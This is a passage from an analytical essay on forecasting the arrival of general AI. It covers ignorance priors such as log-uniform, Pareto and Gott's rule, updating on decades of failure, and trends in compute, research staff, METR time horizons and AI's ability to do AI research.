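Cotton-Barratt's spike is a more practical correction. Brute-force evolution is the sort of slow, repetitive method he had in mind, so a forecaster who believes it would work should keep some probability near the top of the range in case nobody finds a shortcut. With 30% in the spike, the chance of success within the first four orders of magnitude would fall from 20% to 14%.

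### A hump instead of a box

Cotra's report combines six estimates, which she calls anchors, rather than using a flat distribution. She told Daniel Filan in an interview that her model's estimate of the computation needed to train a transformative AI, defined as one that makes the economy grow ten times faster, spans about 22 orders of magnitude. Three of the anchors start from a model that needs about ten times as much computation to run as the human brain does, then use trends in machine learning to estimate how much computation it would take to train. These three estimates range from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. The other three are based on different ideas and fall on either side of that range.

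The combined distribution has a single peak. Cotra noticed that people tended to expect such AI either very soon or in the distant future, and she thought our ignorance justified more probability in between. Her estimate assumes the methods of 2020, and the amount of computation required falls as methods improve.

The shape of the prior can matter a lot. In an invented example, one forecaster uses a box 22 orders of magnitude wide, and another uses a bell curve on the logarithmic scale with 95% of its probability in the same range. The bell curve puts 47% on the middle seven orders, and the box puts 32% there. On the lowest four orders, the bell curve puts 8% and the box 18%. If work has only just entered the range, the box gives more than twice the chance of success in the near future, although both forecasters would describe their uncertainty as "22 orders of magnitude".

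The hump is better if the list of methods behind it is nearly complete. If general AI comes from an unlisted method, the estimates for the listed ones may help little, and the box at least doesn't depend on them. Someone who can name several plausible methods but doubts that the list is nearly complete could average the two distributions.

### Leaving room for "never"

A plain log-uniform prior makes success certain by y. To avoid this, a forecaster can reserve a probability q for the possibility that y will not be enough. If the box is N orders of magnitude wide and k of them are left, the chance of success in the next order is

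(1 − q) / ((1 − q)k + qN) = 1 / (k + qN/(1 − q))

The right-hand side is the formula for a plain box with qN/(1 − q) extra orders of magnitude at the top. Davidson's 20% on a box of twenty orders is therefore equivalent to adding five orders, while effort stays below y. The reserve lowers the chance for the first order from 5% to 4%, and the chance for the last order before evolution's figure from 100% to 17%.

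The same formula applies if the reserved probability is the probability that general AI is impossible. Before effort reaches y, we can't tell a problem that needs more than y from one that has no solution, so a forecaster who cares only about the next few decades doesn't have to decide between them.

Davidson puts a 10% weight on impossibility in his central estimate and 20% in his low estimate. Part of this weight represents the view that general AI has so many independent parts that a century of work had almost no chance of completing them. Failure increases the weight on impossibility, and increases it more when success had seemed more likely. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 per calendar year, an initial weight of 20% rises to 23% by 2020 and lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.2%. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, the weight rises to 67% and lowers the chance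 from 18% to 5.9%. Davidson finds such a large rise implausible and considers it a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

According to a commenter on Karnofsky's post, Cotra reserves about 10% for a different possibility, that no amount of computation would be enough with the ideas of 2020, not even 10^70 FLOP. The commenter suggests that brute-force search might be unable to find some essential design, or that developers might lack suitable data and training environments. A new idea could overcome either obstacle, so this 10% should shrink as ideas accumulate, whereas a weight on strict impossibility would not.

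The biologist J. B. S. Haldane used a similar reserve in 1932 to repair Laplace's rule of succession. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*, explain that Laplace's rule gives a universal law no chance of being true, however many cases have confirmed it. The rule makes an exception certain to turn up eventually. Haldane gave the law a prior probability of its own, P, and applied Laplace's rule only if the law is false. After n confirming cases and no exceptions, the chance that the next case is an exception is

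(1 − P) / ((n + 2)(nP + 1))

Haldane's paper gives the numerator as 1, which Wagenmakers and colleagues correct to 1 − P. When P is one half, the formula reduces to 1/(n + 2)², compared with 1/(n + 2) under Laplace's rule.

For general AI, the "law" is that every year will pass without it. If P is only 10% and 70 years have passed without success, applying Haldane's rule directly gives an 89% probability that general AI will never arrive. The chance of it arriving in the following year is about 0.16%, compared with 1.4% under Laplace's rule. The problem is that Laplace's rule gives the first year a 50% chance, which makes 70 years of failure look like overwhelming evidence for "never". Replacing the 50% with Davidson's 1/300 lowers the probability of "never" to 12%.

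## Updating on failure so far and on visible progress

Once a forecaster has a prior, the first evidence to add is that people have spent an effort z on general AI without success. This rules out every difficulty up to z, so the forecaster removes that part of the prior and scales up the rest. As in the 2013 MIRI model, the median further effort under a Pareto prior is then z × (2^(1/α) − 1), or simply z if α = 1. For a log-uniform prior with upper bound y, setting the updated survival function to one half gives

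ln(y/x) / ln(y/z) = 1/2

median total effort = √(z·y)

This is halfway between z and y on a logarithmic scale. The table shows the median further effort under three priors, in researcher-years, with y set at 10 million.

| Failed effort z | Pareto, α = 1 | Pareto, α = 0.5 | Log-uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 99,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 900,000 |
| 2,500,000 | 2,500,000 | 7,500,000 | 2,500,000 |
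| 9,000,000 | 9,000,000 | 27,000,000 | 487,000 |

Under a Pareto prior, continued failure always increases the median effort still needed, which is proportional to the effort already spent. Under the log-uniform prior, this median grows until the effort spent, z, reaches a quarter of the upper bound, y, and then shrinks. After that point, a forecaster who trusts the upper bound should take each further failure as a sign that success is getting closer.

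### Gott's rule and the Lindy effect

When Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, it was eight years old. He saw nothing special about the timing of his visit, so he gave himself an even chance of seeing the Wall in the middle half of its life. It would then stand for between two and two-thirds and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later. In general, his rule is

P(future duration is at least Y times the present age) = 1/(1 + Y)

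The search for general AI will be 70 years old at the end of 2026. The updated Pareto prior with α = 1 then gives a 50% chance of success between 2050 and 2236. The 95% interval runs from under two years to 2,730 years after the end of 2026.

The rule is a precise version of the Lindy effect. The broad form of the effect requires only a falling hazard rate, so it holds for a Pareto prior with any α. Ord explains that the effect is weak in people because life tables cover millions of deaths, so one person's survival to a given age barely changes the estimated hazard. Nobody has a comparable table for problems like general AI, so the 70 years of failure deserve more weight.

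### Caves's objection

In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, the physicist Carlton Caves (2000) argues that the random timing of Gott's visit adds no information about how long a thing will last. Gott starts from the scale-free prior 1/x, where x is the thing's total duration, and divides by x again because a visitor is less likely to see a long-lived thing at any particular age. But a visitor is also more likely to arrive while a long-lived thing still exists, and the two effects cancel.

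Suppose a wall is equally likely to last 10 years or 40. Someone who arrives at a random moment in history is four times as likely to find the 40-year wall standing. They then learn that the wall is eight years old. A standing 10-year wall is four times as likely to be that age as a standing 40-year wall, because its possible ages span a quarter as many years. This makes the odds even again. Together, the two updates only rule out durations below eight years, which is the basic update.

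To get Gott's rule from the basic update, the forecaster must therefore start with a prior proportional to 1/x². Caves finds one justification for this prior. If someone knows that a process is under way, and their knowledge stays the same when its past and future are stretched by the same factor, their prior must take this form. That condition holds only if they can't identify any time scale for the process's past or future. Ord similarly describes Gott's argument as "highly dependent on knowing exactly nothing".

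The rule fails badly when there is an obvious time scale. It gives a woman celebrating her 50th birthday a one in three chance of living past 150. Caves also collected the ages of 24 dogs from his department and, for each of the six that were over ten years old, offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it would not live to twice its age. The odds were two to one in Gott's favour, although the rule gives each dog an even chance of living that long. Caves isn't impressed by Gott's successful 95% predictions either, because the intervals are so wide. The interval for the musical *Cats* ran from 100 days to 415 years. In a shorter paper, also called *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) concludes that nothing justifies using the rule indiscriminately.

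How much does the objection matter for AI? Caves offers a formula that combines a time scale τ with some belief that a long past predicts a long future:

h(T) = (1/T) × (T/τ)^β

With β = 0 this is Gott's rule, and with β = 1 the hazard rate is constant at 1/τ. For example, τ could be 75 years, the median for the successful ambitious technologies on Davidson's list. After 70 years of failure, the chance of general AI within the next ten years is then 12.5% whether β is 0, 0.5 or 1, because 70 is close to 75. But the chance of waiting more than another 700 years is 9% with β = 0, 1% with β = 0.5 and about 0.01% with β = 1.

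With τ = 300 years, the ten-year chance falls to 6.5% for β = 0.5 and 3.3% for β = 1. Caves's objection therefore matters for short-range forecasts mainly if the forecaster has reason to expect a time scale far from 70 years. It matters a great deal for long-range forecasts, whatever the time scale.

### The next moment is always the likeliest

Another fault of the Pareto prior is that it always makes success more likely at the next moment than at any later one, because its density after the update, α·z^α/x^(α+1), is highest at x = z. With α = 1 and 70 years of failure, the chance that general AI arrives is 1.4% in 2027 and 0.5% in 2076. At the end of 1966, the same prior would have given 1967 a 9% chance, although anyone who had used a computer then could see that general AI was not about to arrive. The log-uniform prior has the same fault, since its density also falls throughout its range.

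One fix is to assume that general AI won't arrive in the next few years. When Davidson did this for 2021 to 2025, his central estimate for general AI by 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6%. Those years have since passed without general AI, so his model still gives 4.6% if we update only on that failure and keep his 2021 forecasts of research effort. But this fix moves the peak probability to the first year after the excluded period, and there is rarely a reason to think general AI is especially likely in that year.

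Bayes's rule gives a smoother version. Let w(x) be the chance that AI would look as it does today if the difficulty were x. The updated density is then proportional to

f(x) × w(x), for x above z

Excluding five years means setting w to 0 for those years and 1 afterwards. The forecaster could instead raise w steadily from 0 to 1 over the next ten years. With α = 1 and 70 years of failure, this gradual rise lowers the chance of success within ten years from 12.5% to 6.4%. Excluding five years gives almost the same figure, 6.3%, but the gradual rise avoids a sudden jump and moves the peak to ten years from now.

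Davidson's assumption that general AI requires several achievements also moves the peak. If it takes ten sequential steps, the yearly chance of success exceeds that in a one-step model only after about 50 years. This corrects the forecast for 1957 but not for 2027, because under the model, the last step could be under way after 70 years.

The 2013 MIRI model avoids the fault by predicting when people will see how far off general AI is, which they could see at any moment. Davidson recommends the same approach for forecasting a large civilisation on Mars, where clear signs would come first. But the approach can't help once the signs have appeared.

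In 2021, AI systems were visibly far from general, which was evidence against success in the next few years. By late 2026, the evidence might favor success soon. If today's AI is what we would expect to see shortly before general AI, then w(x) is highest just above z, and the Pareto distribution's peak there is too low.

### Weighing several priors against the record

A forecaster who can't choose between priors can average them, but must update the weights as well as the priors. If prior i starts with weight w_i and gives probability S_i(z) to failure up to z, its new weight is

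w_i × S_i(z) / (sum of w_j × S_j(z) over all the priors)

Suppose someone gives equal weight to two priors, with first-trial probabilities of 1/10 and 1/100 per calendar year. The chance of failure from 1956 to 2020 was 12% under the first and 61% under the second, so updating on that failure changes their weights to 17% and 83%. Given the failure so far, the chance of general AI by 2036 is 18% under the first prior and 8.9% under the second. The combined forecast is therefore 10%, compared with 13% if the weights had stayed equal.

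Davidson at first thought that updating the weights was optional, then found that skipping it leads to contradictions. For example, a button might either make a sound on half of all presses or never make one, with an even chance of each. Someone who never updates these weights gives each press a 25% chance of a sound, which implies a 58% chance of at least one sound in three presses. But they also believe there is a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound, so the chance of hearing one can't be higher than 50%.

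Reweighting lowers the weight of priors that gave early success a high probability. When Davidson combined a calendar-year prior with an aggressive one based on computation, the aggressive prior's weight fell from 50% to 23%, and the forecast fell from 13% to 8.3%. The weight of a different computation prior rose to 55%, but this prior started counting only when computers passed a threshold based on the brain, so it had hardly begun to make predictions that could fail. Surviving this test is therefore weak evidence for a prior with a late start date.

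Visible progress also can't count for or against any of these priors, because they give probabilities only for whether general AI has arrived. A forecaster with a Pareto prior would update on the failure so far in the same way whether AI had made no progress since 1970 or had proved the Riemann hypothesis. To use evidence of progress, the forecaster needs a model that relates what AI can do now to how much work remains.

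### How much ignorance is left?

Davidson says a prior like his stops being useful when people can measure the distance to a goal and the speed of progress, as engineers did for the number of transistors on a chip. He says it is also unnecessary for predicting the release date of an iPhone that Apple has already announced.

For AI, the best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon, the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives time horizons of about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by early 2026. That is a 1,440-fold increase in about four years, or a doubling roughly every four and a half months.

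With a trend like this, the forecaster's uncertainty is about what horizon general AI would need, which nobody knows. Suppose it is somewhere between a working month of 167 hours and a working lifetime of 80,000 hours. If the trend continued, AI would reach the first in mid-2027 and the second around the start of 2031, so a range of almost 500-fold in the horizon leaves a range of less than four years in the date. By comparison, the middle 50% of the distribution from Gott's rule spans nearly two centuries.

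The trend might not continue, and time horizons might not measure everything that matters. Kwa reported a gap of up to a hundredfold between software and operating a computer by sight. Even a gap that large would add only about two and a half years at the same pace, but the pace may differ between kinds of work. Someone who extrapolates the trend no longer treats the scale of the problem as unknown, but assumes that a particular measure captures it.

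Current forecasts suggest how strong people think the evidence of progress is. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and failure until the end of 2026, general AI has a 6% chance of arriving by 2050. The expert panel whose median is 2050 gives general AI, by its own definition, a 50% chance by then. To raise the probability from 6% to 50%, the evidence of progress has to favour arrival by 2050 by about 15 to 1. If we start instead from a Pareto prior with α = 1, which gives 26%, the ratio only has to be about 3 to 1.

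### Can AI do AI research?

AI that could do AI research would make it much easier to supply the remaining effort, so tests of this ability are especially informative. AI systems already do much of the routine work in AI research. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes one model carrying out the later stage of another model's training from a fairly vague prompt. It also reports that Anthropic says Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts.

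Inventing new methods is harder. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI models could match a training technique that humans had recently invented and the models had never seen. In this technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the best result achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether AI can invent methods.

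Other tests had similar results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two cases in which agents tried to answer the main question of an unpublished paper. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing time, and did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models, given 12 hours, fell short of the target on a set of 25 machine-learning research problems.

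These results fit two explanations. AI may be getting steadily better at research, with 15% as an early point in that trend. Or it may be getting better at carrying out ideas while its ability to find them improves much more slowly. One human invention and two papers are too few to tell which is right. Repeating the tests with later models, on inventions those models have not seen, would provide better evidence.

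Epoch AI's *Toward an O∗NET for AI R&D* proposes a broader measure. It divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. Forecasters could then extrapolate the share of tasks that AI has automated. But most of the remaining difficulty could lie in a single task, so an average rating close to 5 would not guarantee that the work was nearly finished.

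### The case for a missing idea

If general AI needs a new idea, progress on known tasks may be a poor guide to when it will arrive. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* contrasts two kinds of improvement. An AI system made code used in the protein-folding program AlphaFold over 15% faster than the best human versions, though the expert engineers who set the problem saw its strategy as similar to that of the best humans, "but executed better". Muon, a human contribution from October 2024, came from original research into the mathematics of training and cut the training time of a small language model by 21%. If general AI depends on contributions like Muon, forecasters may still know very little about the scale of the remaining work.

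General AI would take much longer if several parts were missing instead of one. Davidson supposes that people have worked on each missing part since 1956 and applies Laplace's rule to each separately. If none had been solved by 2020, the chance of general AI by 2036 is 20% with one missing part, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. By 2120, the chances are 61%, 37% and 22%. These low figures depend on the parts being independent, meaning that solving one gives no evidence about how hard the others are. Davidson calls this assumption fairly unrealistic.

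They also depend on when people began looking for each idea, which Davidson mentions but doesn't model. People may notice that a part is missing only once AI is good enough to reveal it. If three parts are still missing at the end of 2026 and people have worked on each for 70 years, Laplace's rule gives a 0.2% chance of finding all three within ten years. If they have worked on each for only five years, the chance is 24%. Someone who argues that a missing idea means a long wait should therefore say what the idea has to achieve and how long people have been trying to achieve it.

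A forecaster can combine the trend with the possibility of a missing idea. Suppose the trend gives an 80% chance of general AI by the end of 2036 if no idea is missing, and there is a 30% chance that one is. If one is missing, a Pareto prior with α = 1, counted from 1956, gives a 12.5% chance by the same date. The combined forecast is 60%. If 2036 then ended without general AI, the probability of a missing idea would rise from 30% to 65%, and the median further wait if one were missing would be 80 years.

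## Turning effort into dates

Most of the forecasts so far measure effort in calendar years, which need no conversion into dates. But this counts a year in which a few dozen people worked on AI as much as a year in which many thousands did. A forecaster can count researcher-years or computation instead, but must then also predict how fast these will grow. Davidson tries all three measures. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036, given that no one had built it by 2020, is 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computation. His low estimates hardly differ (1.5%, 2% and 2%), while his high ones are 9%, 15% and 25%.

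### Why faster growth gives a higher figure

For researcher-years, Davidson starts from his calendar-year estimate and asks how fast research effort grows in a typical field. He uses 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014. If AI research had grown at that rate, he would leave the calendar-year forecast alone. He estimates that it has grown by 11% a year, based on the number of peer-reviewed AI papers. At that rate, one year brings as much proportional growth as two and a half typical years. The 64 years of failure therefore count as 159 and the 16 years to 2036 as 40. With his cutoff of 299 years, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

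40 / (299 + 159 + 40) = 8%

Faster growth adds past failures as well as future attempts, which limits its effect. If growth has been steady since 1956, this method can't give a probability above 16/80, or 20%, however fast the growth. A higher probability requires growth to speed up.

Davidson measures computation by the largest amount anyone has used to develop a single AI system, and averages four models. Two are the log-uniform and evolution-based models. A third gives AGI a 50% chance by 10^24 FLOP, roughly what a human brain computes by age 30. The fourth converts from researcher-years by treating one doubling of total research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation. He bases this ratio on image recognition, where better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance 44-fold in seven years, while total research roughly doubled. The average probability is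 11% if the largest training run in 2036 costs $100 million and 20% if it costs $100 billion.

The lower spending assumption now looks too low. It implies a largest run of about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2036, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in 2025, already took about 5 × 10^26. That is 500 times the 10^24 FLOP in the third model. The absence of AGI at that scale is weaker evidence against the model than the 500-fold increase suggests, because the model counts percentage increases from under a million FLOP in 1956. Under the model, there was a 47% chance that AGI would still not exist at Grok 4's level of compute.

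### Why percentages?

Davidson treats each 1% increase in total researcher-years as a trial, instead of each researcher-year. His reason comes from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. If A is the level of technology and r the number of researchers, then

dA/dt = δ r A^φ

where δ is a constant and φ measures how much past progress helps or hinders new research. In the twentieth century, the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly constant percentage rate, which suggests that φ is below 1. Adding up the progress over time gives

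A = k R^(1/(1−φ))

where R is the total researcher-years so far and k is a constant. Every 1% increase in R therefore improves technology by the same percentage. If each 1% improvement in technology has the same unknown chance of producing general AI, then so does each 1% increase in R.

That last step is a judgement, since one could instead give the same chance to each absolute improvement in technology. Davidson rejects this alternative because impressive breakthroughs don't seem to become more frequent with each further 1% of progress, and because the alternative would concentrate the forecast in fewer orders of magnitude.

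His choice means that the number of trials grows with the logarithm of effort, so his Lomax distribution, which has a power-law tail, is over the logarithm of effort rather than effort itself. The difference is very large when effort grows exponentially.

### From growth to a yearly chance

Suppose total effort is z today and z·e^(gt) after t more years. Under a Pareto prior over effort,

P(no success within t years) = (z / (z·e^(gt)))^α = e^(−αgt)

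The waiting time is exponentially distributed, with a constant hazard rate of αg per year. The chance of success per unit of effort keeps falling, but the effort per year rises just fast enough to make up for it. The waiting time therefore has no heavy tail, and further failure no longer lengthens the expected wait.

Under a log-uniform prior with upper bound y,

P(success within t years) = gt / ln(y/z)

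until effort reaches y. The prior spreads its probability evenly over dates.

The two priors can give very different forecasts. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the training computation of notable AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. Even at a slightly slower fourfold rate, a Pareto prior with α = 1 gives general AI a 1 − 1/4 = 75% chance every year. A log-uniform prior with twenty orders of magnitude left gives it a log₁₀(4)/20, or 3%, chance in the next year.

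Applied to calendar years, a Pareto prior with α = 1 seemed modest, giving a 1.4% chance of general AI in 2027. Applied to computation, it gives a 90% chance that general AI needs less than ten times today's total, a level that fourfold annual growth would reach in 20 months. The record since 2020 is strong evidence against this prior. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computation behind leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since then. The chance of getting through that increase without general AI was 1 in 10,000 under the Pareto prior, but 80% under a log-uniform prior with twenty orders of magnitude left in 2020. Someone who favoured the Pareto by 1,000 to 1 in 2020 should now favour the log-uniform by 8 to 1.

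A soft cutoff doesn't remove the problem. Under a Lomax prior with α = 1, the chance of success rises from 10% to 90% as effort grows 81-fold. That takes 42 years if effort grows by 11% a year, but less than three years if it grows fivefold each year. Davidson objects to a similar spike that appears when he tries counting each researcher-year as a trial, because nobody in 1956 had reason to think success was much more likely after 50 years than after 30 or 70.

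Choosing α = 1 for every measure is also inconsistent. If an input Y always equals X^k, then

P(Y > y) = P(X > y^(1/k))

so a Pareto prior on X with exponent α becomes a Pareto prior on Y with exponent α/k. For example, if computation grows fourfold a year and research by 11%, computation grows as about the thirteenth power of research. An exponent of 1 for researcher-years then implies 0.075 for computation, and both give a 10% chance of success per year.

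A log-uniform prior stays log-uniform under the same change, but it narrows from twenty orders of magnitude of computation to one and a half orders of magnitude of researcher-years. That is too narrow to pass Cotton-Barratt's test of ignorance, so a forecaster may pass the test when measuring effort in computation but fail it when using researcher-years.

If growth stops and yearly effort levels off at r, total effort rises in a straight line. The Pareto's hazard rate becomes

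αr / (z + rt)

which falls with time. After fourfold growth, the latest year accounts for three quarters of all effort so far. With α = 1, the chance of success would be 43% in the first year without growth and 9% in the tenth, given failure until then. If the forecaster counts only the largest training run, the chance drops to zero as soon as runs stop growing, because repeating a run of the same size adds no new trial.

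Davidson shows how long AGI could take to arrive if the number of researchers stops growing. In one example, the number grows by 4.3% a year for 150 years and then stays constant. The chance that AGI still hasn't arrived is 67% after those 150 years, 60% after 300 and 51% after 10,000.

### How fast are the inputs growing?

Recent growth is far above 11% a year. Epoch AI finds that training computation for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Methods also use that computation more efficiently. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) that efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites projections of two- to sixfold growth.

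Research staff are harder to count. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses growth of about 2.4-fold a year at leading laboratories. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* puts total staff growth at 2-fold for OpenAI, 2.4-fold for Anthropic and 1.4-fold for DeepMind, but also gives estimates from Epoch AI's data of 1.7-fold for OpenAI and 3-fold for Anthropic. Many of the new employees are not researchers. Epoch AI found that sales and related roles rose within a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's job openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's.

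The table shows what these rates imply. The last column assumes that each measure has twenty orders of magnitude left, though no forecaster could consistently believe this of all the measures at once.

| Measure of effort | Growth per year | Yearly chance, Pareto with α = 1 | Yearly chance, log-uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years, as Davidson estimated | 1.11-fold | 10% | 0.2% |
| Staff at leading laboratories | 2.4-fold | 58% | 1.9% |
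| Training computation | 5-fold | 80% | 3.5% |
| Training computation times efficiency | 17.5-fold | 94% | 6.2% |

Forecasts that count percentage increases change much less. If research keeps growing by 11% a year, Davidson's researcher-year model gives AGI a 5% chance in the ten years after 2026. If total research instead grows 2.4-fold a year for three years and then returns to 11% growth, the chance is 14%. Even this probably overstates the effect, because the leading laboratories employ only some of the world's AI researchers.

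### Does an agent's work count?

Staff numbers also leave out the work of AI agents. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* cites OpenAI's measurement of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation in mid-August 2026. Counting agent and human workdays equally would make OpenAI's research effort about four times what its staff provide, but according to the paper, agents' running time does not measure effective research labour.

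Tadepalli gives a reason not to add them up. The usual economic model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides research into tasks that depend on one another, only some of which AI can do. If AI can do a share s of the tasks, then even unlimited AI labour can't multiply the output of the human researchers by more than

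(1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. With his value of 0.61, the limit is about 6 if AI can do half the tasks and about 370 if it can do 90% of them.

The gains so far appear to be much smaller. When METR (2026) surveyed technical staff, the median respondent reported that AI tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. A later analysis by METR (2026) uses an eightfold rise in code output per contributor at Anthropic to estimate the gain in research output. The result depends on the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If that share was a third, research output about doubles, whether coding is a poor substitute for other research work (σ = 0.5) or a good one (σ = 2). According to Globaia, METR estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before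 on well-specified tasks, and that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup.

Doubling total effort once would hardly change these forecasts, since under a log-uniform prior with twenty orders of magnitude left, it adds only a 1.5% chance of success. Continued growth in agent labour would matter far more. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. Tadepalli's central estimate is that the amount of a given task each unit of computation can do also grows 2.5-fold a year. If companies gave agents a constant share of their chips, agent labour would therefore grow about sixfold a year. Once agents did most of the research, counting researcher-years would be much like counting computation, and α = 1 would again make success look almost certain within a few years.

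### This decade or bust?

If the yearly chance of building general AI depends on how fast effort grows, a slowdown in that growth should lower it. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) sums up this argument as "this decade or bust", where "bust" means only a lower probability per year. Training computation has grown more than fourfold a year, and he thinks limits on chips, power and the share of GDP that can go to training will end this by about 2030. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms, and the easiest improvements would already have been found.

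To put numbers on the argument, suppose we use a log-uniform prior and general AI needs at most 14 more orders of magnitude of computation, roughly the gap between Grok 4's training and evolution's total. Suppose also that training computation grows fivefold a year from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030. After that, spending stays flat, and computation grows only because chips deliver 49% more per dollar each year, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2023. The second and third rows also count efficiency gains as effort.

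| What counts as effort | Success by end of 2030 | 2031 to 2040 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation only | 20% | 12% | 68% |
| Computation and efficiency, which slow down together | 36% | 22% | 42% |
| Computation and efficiency, which keeps growing 3.5-fold a year | 36% | 51% | 13% |

In the first two rows, the probability for each year falls by about three quarters after 2030, as Patel expects. In the third row, it falls by only about two fifths, and the 2030s are the most likely decade. His argument therefore depends heavily on whether algorithmic progress slows along with growth in computation.

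Whitfill and colleagues assume that progress in algorithms is limited by the computation available for experiments, not by the number of researchers. Efficiency then grows in proportion to computation, and halving the growth rate of computation also halves the growth rate of time horizons. OpenAI's spending projections imply that growth in computation will slow from about 2028. In the model, this slowdown pushes back the arrival of AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families and found that time horizons rose with computation roughly as a power law, with some levelling off at the top.

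The forecast starts from a time horizon that doubles every seven months. At the faster pace since 2023, AI would be able to do month-long tasks in 2027, before the projected slowdown, so the slowdown would not delay that milestone. It could still delay general AI by a long time if general AI requires much longer horizons.

AI might also speed up its own development after computation stops growing. Tadepalli models this with fixed computation and a fixed number of human researchers. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI's efficiency and the range of research tasks it can do each increase fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The efficiency condition is met by the smaller margin. He estimates that each doubling of total research produces 1.07 doublings of efficiency, and the model requires more than one. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, but he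 says this is not the probability of such an acceleration. If it happened, the yearly chance of general AI could rise after 2030. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration in progress.

The slowdown might also be gentler than the table assumes. Epoch AI explains that leading companies can expand their computation faster than the world's supply of AI chips grows by taking a larger share of that supply, but only for a few more years. Their growth would then depend on total chip production. If production kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the yearly chance from computation would fall by about 43% rather than three quarters. Longer training runs, which account for about a third of growth, are also a temporary source. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training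 durations reach their limits* projects that runs could last a full year by around 2029, with a 90% interval from 2026 to 2036. Much longer runs appear unlikely under current conditions.

Computation may also be the wrong measure of effort for the obstacle that worries Patel most. He argues that AI models can't learn on the job as people do, and he gives even odds that they will be able to by 2032, after the slowdown he predicts in the growth of computation. If general AI depends on a new idea for solving this problem, that slowdown matters mainly because it limits experiments. Researcher-years might then be the better measure, and *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* forecasts no hard limit on the growth of company staff before 2033.

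## Using the prior to decide where and when to spend effort

A funder who can't say how hard a problem is still has to decide whether to pay for more work on it. Under a log-uniform prior with bounds x and y, raising total effort from z to 2z adds

ln(2z/x) / ln(y/x) − ln(z/x) / ln(y/x) = ln 2 / ln(y/x)

to the chance of success, whatever z is. Cotton-Barratt calls these logarithmic returns. Differentiating gives the chance that one more unit of effort succeeds, 1/(z ln(y/x)). Once an effort z has failed, this becomes the familiar hazard rate, 1/(z ln(y/z)), or α/z for a Pareto prior. Each is a constant or slowly changing number, k, divided by the effort so far.

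Two problems from Cotton-Barratt's list, with invented figures, illustrate the effect of the 1/z factor. Suppose people have spent 100,000 researcher-years on fusion and 1,000 on writing down a description of human values, and that either could take up to 10 million. Under log-uniform priors, one more researcher-year has a 1 in 460,000 chance of solving fusion and a 1 in 9,200 chance of completing the description, which is 50 times as high. Under Pareto priors with the same α, the chance of completing the description would be 100 times as high as the chance of solving fusion.

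Whole fields can have logarithmic returns too. Cotton-Barratt considers a field whose problems are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude of difficulty, with no link between difficulty and benefit. The problems in each tenfold range of difficulty then bring the same total benefit as those in the range below, but take ten times the work. In one of his simulations, people work in parallel on 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. As total effort rises from 200 to 1,000 units, the return on an extra unit falls about fourfold, close to the fivefold fall that logarithmic returns imply. The fit gets worse as the field runs out of problems. He excludes fields in which one discovery is worth far more than the rest, and general AI would probably make AI research such a field.

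### The difference extra effort makes

Cotton-Barratt warns against choosing problems by their chance of immediate success. In his example, an extra $100 for fusion may still bring the eventual solution slightly closer. The relevant comparison is between the future with the extra money and the future without it.

He works this out in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). Let B be the benefit of having the solution for one year. If other people would solve the problem in a year when they do R units of work, one extra unit now brings the solution forward by 1/R of a year, which is worth B/R. He then assumes that everyone else's effort grows at a steady rate whatever the funder does, and that the prior is log-uniform. Averaging over the possible dates gives

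value of one extra unit ≈ pB / (R ln(y/z))

where R is now the current yearly effort and p is the chance of success by the time effort reaches y. For fusion, Cotton-Barratt guesses that the world spends $5 billion a year, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is an even chance of success within 100 times the effort so far. Each extra dollar is then worth about $22. If the even chance required 10,000 times the effort so far, the figure would still be $11.

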